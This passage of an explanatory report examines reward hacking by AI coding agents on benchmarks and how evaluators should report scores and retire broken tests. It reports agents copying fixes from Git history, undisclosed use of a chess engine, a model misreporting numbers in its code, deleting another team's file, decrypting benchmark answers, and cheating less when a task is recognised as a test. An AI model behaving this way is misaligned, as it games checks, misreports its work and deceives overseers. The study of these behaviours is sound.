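The second comparison is unfair to Fable 5, which could probably have solved many of the tasks it exploited. Fable 5 had violations on 24 of the 36 tasks that both models passed, and Fable 5.1 passed at least 20 of those 24 without a violation. Determining which model is better at repairing bugs would require rerunning both on the tasks with the shortcuts closed.

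### Why the rates fell

Little of the fall comes from exploitable tasks dropping out of the comparison. That accounts for about 7 of the 62 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For OpenAI, violations disappeared from 71 tasks, but the number of passed tasks fell by only eight.

Closed access could explain much more of the fall, most of which was in exploits that used a project's Git history. Across all five benchmarks in the study, these exploits fell from 33 to 7 between the two Fable models, and from 84 to 1 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A change to the containers could produce this pattern without any change in the models, so Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment.

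Fable 5.1 exploited a readable history in some runs, so those runs must still have had one. There is no such evidence for Astra on SWE-bench Pro, because its only violation was on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Astra's 0% exploit rate on SWE-bench Pro could mean either that it ignored a readable history or that it had none to read.

Results on the other benchmarks are mixed evidence that the models themselves changed. On Terminal-Bench, violations fell from 10 of 78 passed tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol to none of 68 for Astra. But Fable 5 had one violation in 67 tasks there and Fable 5.1 had two, and on Agents' Last Exam each had two in 21 tasks. Anthropic's improvement was mostly on SWE-bench Pro, where access to the history mattered most.

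### Gray Swan's December 2026 results

A better comparison would put all the models in the same environments. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, TechRadar, 6 December 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. That finding matches the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan had launched earlier that week.

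Gray Swan's reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their rates over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Some of the results:

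| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers almost the whole range between GPT-6.2 Sol's rate and Gemini 4 Neon's. The gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

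The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is good evidence that newer models sometimes do behave better, since closing a leak for only one model shouldn't affect a test that all the models take. But it is weak evidence of how far benchmark scores are inflated, because the test counts some bad conduct that would add nothing to a coding score. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file that another team was using. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

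OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also reports a drop. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Changed training is a plausible cause, but a halving is much less than a fall from 68% to zero, and the flags cover more than exploits. OpenAI also warns that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations can show.

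### What a low rate can hide

A model may cheat less in tests because it recognises them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides the clearest sign of this, from a small experiment that it describes as very tentative. In one environment with a planted shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

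Anthropic's own measurements also suggest that its models are increasingly aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that, according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, this awareness shaped at least one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The card gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

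If an agent behaves honestly only because it recognises that it is being tested, fewer of its passes come from exploits, which still helps anyone judging its benchmark score. But the agent may behave differently in real work, which is a concern for anyone who plans to use it there.

People and programs that check for exploits can also miss them. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a research institute that works on AI risk, notes that exploits are becoming more complex and take more steps. When peralice skimmed the runs by Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating, they looked like false alarms, but the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. A detector may therefore miss a larger share of exploits by newer models than by older ones,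 which would lower the measured rate even if the behaviour hadn't changed. Simple copying from a project's history is easy to detect, though, so missed exploits probably don't explain most of the fall on SWE-bench Pro.

The same model's exploit rate can also vary widely between settings. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that the test would measure its ability at chess and left a chess program accessible. Astra used the program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. After Hoang changed the instructions to define "your own ability" as relying on its own thinking, Astra used the program in none of five attempts. Hoang argues that the original wording was ambiguous, so the 20 runs may show a misunderstanding more than dishonesty. Either way, Astra's 0% exploit rate on SWE-bench Pro doesn't predict its rate on a task with vaguer rules.

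How often an agent cheats also depends on what it has seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to see. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Comparing two models would therefore be unfair if only one model's scaffold shared notes between attempts.

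Changes in training probably explain some of the recent fall, because newer models also do better when all models are tested on the same scenarios. How much they explain on SWE-bench Pro is still unknown. Researchers could find out by running Fable 5, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks, in containers that still hold the later history, with the same instructions and number of attempts. If the newer models did not use the history, lack of access could not be the reason. Repeating the runs with and without a line identifying the task as a benchmark would show how much that information reduces exploitation.

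## Reporting a score and retiring a benchmark

Luo and colleagues couldn't explain why exploit rates fell on SWE-bench Pro, because the runs they compared may have given agents different access to the projects' histories. Readers who see only scores have the same problem, because they can't tell whether the test conditions differed. Evaluators can prevent this by publishing the test conditions and how they treated exploited passes with each score.

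### What a bare score hides

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the tasks that involve the booking database, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the scoring. The verifier ran only if a conversation formally ended, and the general scaffold often stopped without triggering the verifier. The verifier scored only 51% of that scaffold's attempts, and the harness recorded the rest as failures. When Liu scored those remaining attempts from the saved records, the two scaffolds tied.

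The error here made scores too low, and no agent exploited anything. But a reader who saw "51% of attempts scored" next to the result would have known to distrust the score. Such figures are rare. Liu cites *Rollout Cards*, a paper that examined 50 research repositories and found none that reported failed or skipped runs.

A score also depends on the version of the scoring code. Liu rescored old runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with newer versions of its code. One announced correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to joint fifth. On four other sets of results, the newer code misidentified the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program reported no error. Liu recommends that anyone who rescores old runs publish a table of the scores before and after. Epoch AI keeps a dated list of changes to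 its version of SWE-bench Verified and notes whether each should affect existing scores.

How evaluators treat exploited passes can affect a score as much as how many there are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects two BrowseComp scores after a better detector found exploits that the first one had missed. For the single-agent score, Anthropic marked three answers as wrong, which lowered it from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent score, it blocked the leaked pages and reran 11 questions. The agents got eight right again, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%, which readers can calculate because Anthropic stated which method it used for each score.

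### A model report

This report is for an invented model on an invented benchmark, and all the numbers are invented too.

| Line | Entry | How a reader uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | How often Model X, with this scaffold, can diagnose and repair a bug in one attempt, given a written report and the old code | To decide whether the score is relevant to their own work |
| Versions | ExampleBench 2.1 (400 tasks), container images of 3 October 2026, verifier 2.1.3 | To find other scores that are comparable |
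| Agent | Model X at high effort, Scaffold Y 1.4, published prompt, limit of 200 steps | To check whether a rival's lead could come from its scaffold or a higher limit |
| Allowed resources | The code's history up to the bug report, and package downloads. The prompt forbids looking up the fix | To look for open shortcuts. Here, a newer release of the project could contain the fix |
| Attempts scored | 394 of 400. Six crashed and count as failures | To see that crashes cost at most 1.5 points |
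| Original score | 300 of 400 (75%), with exploited passes counted as successes | To see how often the agent got credit by any means |
| Audit | A model judge read all 300 passes and flagged 40. Two people confirmed 36 of those as exploited, then read 100 of the other 260 and found no exploits | To estimate the audit's errors. The judge could have missed about eight exploited passes (3% of 260) |
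| Exploited passes counted as failures | 264 of 400 (66%) | To get a cautious estimate of skill |
| Strict rerun | 280 of 400 (70%, margin of error 4.5 points), with package downloads blocked | To get the best available estimate for the claim |
| Records | Trajectories for 50 randomly chosen tasks are public. Auditors can request the rest | To check the audit |

A company that wants an agent to repair its private code should use the 70% score. The audit found 36 exploited passes, but the rerun had only 20 fewer passes than the original, so Model X could probably have repaired about 16 of those bugs without copying.

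Suppose a rival company advertises 74% on the same benchmark and gives none of the other lines. That is below Model X's original score and above its strict one. A buyer can't say which model is better without knowing whether the 74% is comparable to the original score or the strict one.

The audit line should state what the auditors found, which may differ from what the agent did. NIST, for example, described its counts as detections by its current tool. If nobody has done a strict rerun, the evaluator can still give the score under each treatment, as METR did with its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the range is wide, readers will at least know not to rely on any one figure.

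### Whether to publish the trajectories

Public trajectories let outsiders find mistakes that the evaluator missed. NIST notes that after users discovered future commits in SWE-bench's containers, they could use the published logs to assess the effect on the leaderboard. The SWE-bench maintainer who searched submissions for copied fixes wrote the script in a day. Liu found the errors in HAL and τ²-bench without running any agents. HAL's team used a language model to help analyse logs from four of its benchmarks, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that many agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online.

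Public records can still mislead auditors. τ-bench's verifier computes the correct final database by replaying the reference solution in the agent's environment, which adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the verifier's steps in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete reference solution. An auditor could easily conclude that the agent had found the answer key. The harness should therefore label each action with its source.

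The main drawback of publishing trajectories is that successful ones contain solutions, which later agents can look up during a test or learn in training. Encryption may not prevent this if the key is also public. During one test, Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp's published answers, as described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

Logs can also expose passwords and access keys. *Soei* (2026), which presents a system for recording what coding agents do, found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of 45 sessions from one developer's work. Agents had repeated secrets in their messages and put them into commands. Benchmark containers probably hold fewer secrets than a developer's computer, but evaluators should still search the logs before releasing them.

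NIST suggests sharing trajectories for a representative subset of tasks, or at least the test configuration and the review method. The evaluator should pick the subset at random, since a hand-picked one could leave out unfavorable runs. Once the trajectories are public, those tasks are no longer safe to use in future scores. The remaining trajectories can go to auditors who agree not to publish them.

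### OpenAI's two decisions

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It gave two reasons, faulty tests and training contamination.

It found the faulty tests by auditing 138 tasks that o3 often failed. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. In one task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description doesn't give that name, so an agent that wrote a correct repair with a differently named function would fail.

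Contamination made this worse, because a model that has memorized the human fix can supply the missing details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an edit_only parameter that the instructions didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete human-written fix.

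OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July. By then, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 tasks as suspicious, then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first review, agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

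The two decisions were about contamination and faulty tests, not agents exploiting the environment during the test. Sealing the container would not have fixed the contamination or the faulty tests. The copying that Cursor found was a separate reason to distrust SWE-bench Pro scores.

The two kinds of fault make the 80.3% hard to interpret. A model with that score fails about 144 tasks. OpenAI's agents found loose tests in about 30 of the 200 tasks they judged broken, which leaves at least 170 with some other fault, such as an unstated requirement. Even if all the model's failures were among those 170, it must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have inferred the requirement from the surrounding code, remembered the fix or copied it, and the score can't show which.

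### DeepSWE's revision

DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks that the startup Datacurve wrote from scratch and released in May 2026. According to details in Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*, the withdrawn scores were very low solve rates that an auditor had posted for one rival model, and they seem to have been the auditor's own. Yet the same article reported that Datacurve had to retract its scores because its testers had shown a model the hidden tests.

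In June, Datacurve announced version 1.1 of its benchmark as a revision and published the old and new scores side by side (DeepSWE, 2026). In the new version, the harness tests only the agent's committed changes, and does so in a fresh container. Datacurve's dataset page describes the same process. Datacurve also removed unreliable tests and fixed software dependencies that had changed since release.

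Mentat also wrote that Claude had read the finished fixes in the containers' Git history. Datacurve searched the original projects for code resembling its tasks and found none, so DeepSWE's containers should have had no such fixes. If Datacurve caught Claude doing this, it was probably on another benchmark.

Most scores changed by only a few points between versions, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%, overtaking Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 32% to 30%. The old scores are still usable, but only for comparison with each other.

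*Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026), an outside audit of DeepSWE's first version, had already checked whether each reference solution passed its task's verifier. At first all 113 failed because Kim's computer lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, and Kim couldn't tell whether the cause was a broken task, an unreliable test or changed dependencies. The check took less than an hour and cost under a dollar, so developers have little excuse for releasing a benchmark without it.

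### When to repair, restrict or retire

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons to withdraw a benchmark in whole or in part, including saturation (scores close to the maximum), memorised answers, labelling errors and tasks that no longer matter. None covers agents finding the answer or tampering with the scoring during a test. For agent benchmarks, it makes sense to add three more reasons.

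Some shortcuts come from a benchmark's basic structure, and removing them requires a redesign. SWE-bench Verified, for example, stayed highly exploitable after repair. A redesigned benchmark would need a new version number because its scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones. Until the redesign is ready, the maintainers could restrict the leaderboard to submissions with complete trajectories and an audit.

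**Too few valid tasks remain.** Removing faulty tasks makes each remaining score noisier. If two models each pass about a fraction *p* of *N* tasks, and their results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

When two models each pass about 80% of tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is 4.1 points for SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Removing 30% of the tasks raises the margin to 4.9 points, which is tolerable, but with only 100 tasks left it would be 11 points. Comparing the models task by task usually narrows the margin, because many of the same tasks are hard for both.

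Even a large set of valid tasks is little use for comparing models that pass nearly all of them. Claude Opus 5 failed only about four of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so a better model could beat it by at most 0.6 points. The benchmark is still useful for comparing smaller or cheaper models, which is a good reason to restrict it to that purpose instead of retiring it.

**The audit misses too many exploits.** An audit can't support a ranking if the exploits it might have missed could explain the gap between models. In the invented report above, eight missed exploits would add two points to a score, so counting confirmed exploits as failures couldn't establish a two-point lead. Builders can test their auditors by mixing in runs with known exploits and counting how many the auditors catch. They should repeat the test with exploits from the newest models. If the auditors miss too many and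 no strict rerun is possible, the builders should stop publishing rankings.

Builders should set these limits before release, because later they will have a reputation to protect. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies also have little incentive to abandon a benchmark that makes their models look good. They propose that government agencies or industry groups publish their own lists of withdrawn benchmarks and let developers appeal.

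*ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, was released with a plan to hold back or rotate some tasks, retire any that leak or become too easy, and keep a public log of repairs.

When only part of a benchmark is withdrawn, San Joaquin and colleagues want the notice to state which tasks remain valid and how to interpret past results. They also want researchers to keep access to the withdrawn material. Liu could correct HAL's scores only because the old trajectories were still available.
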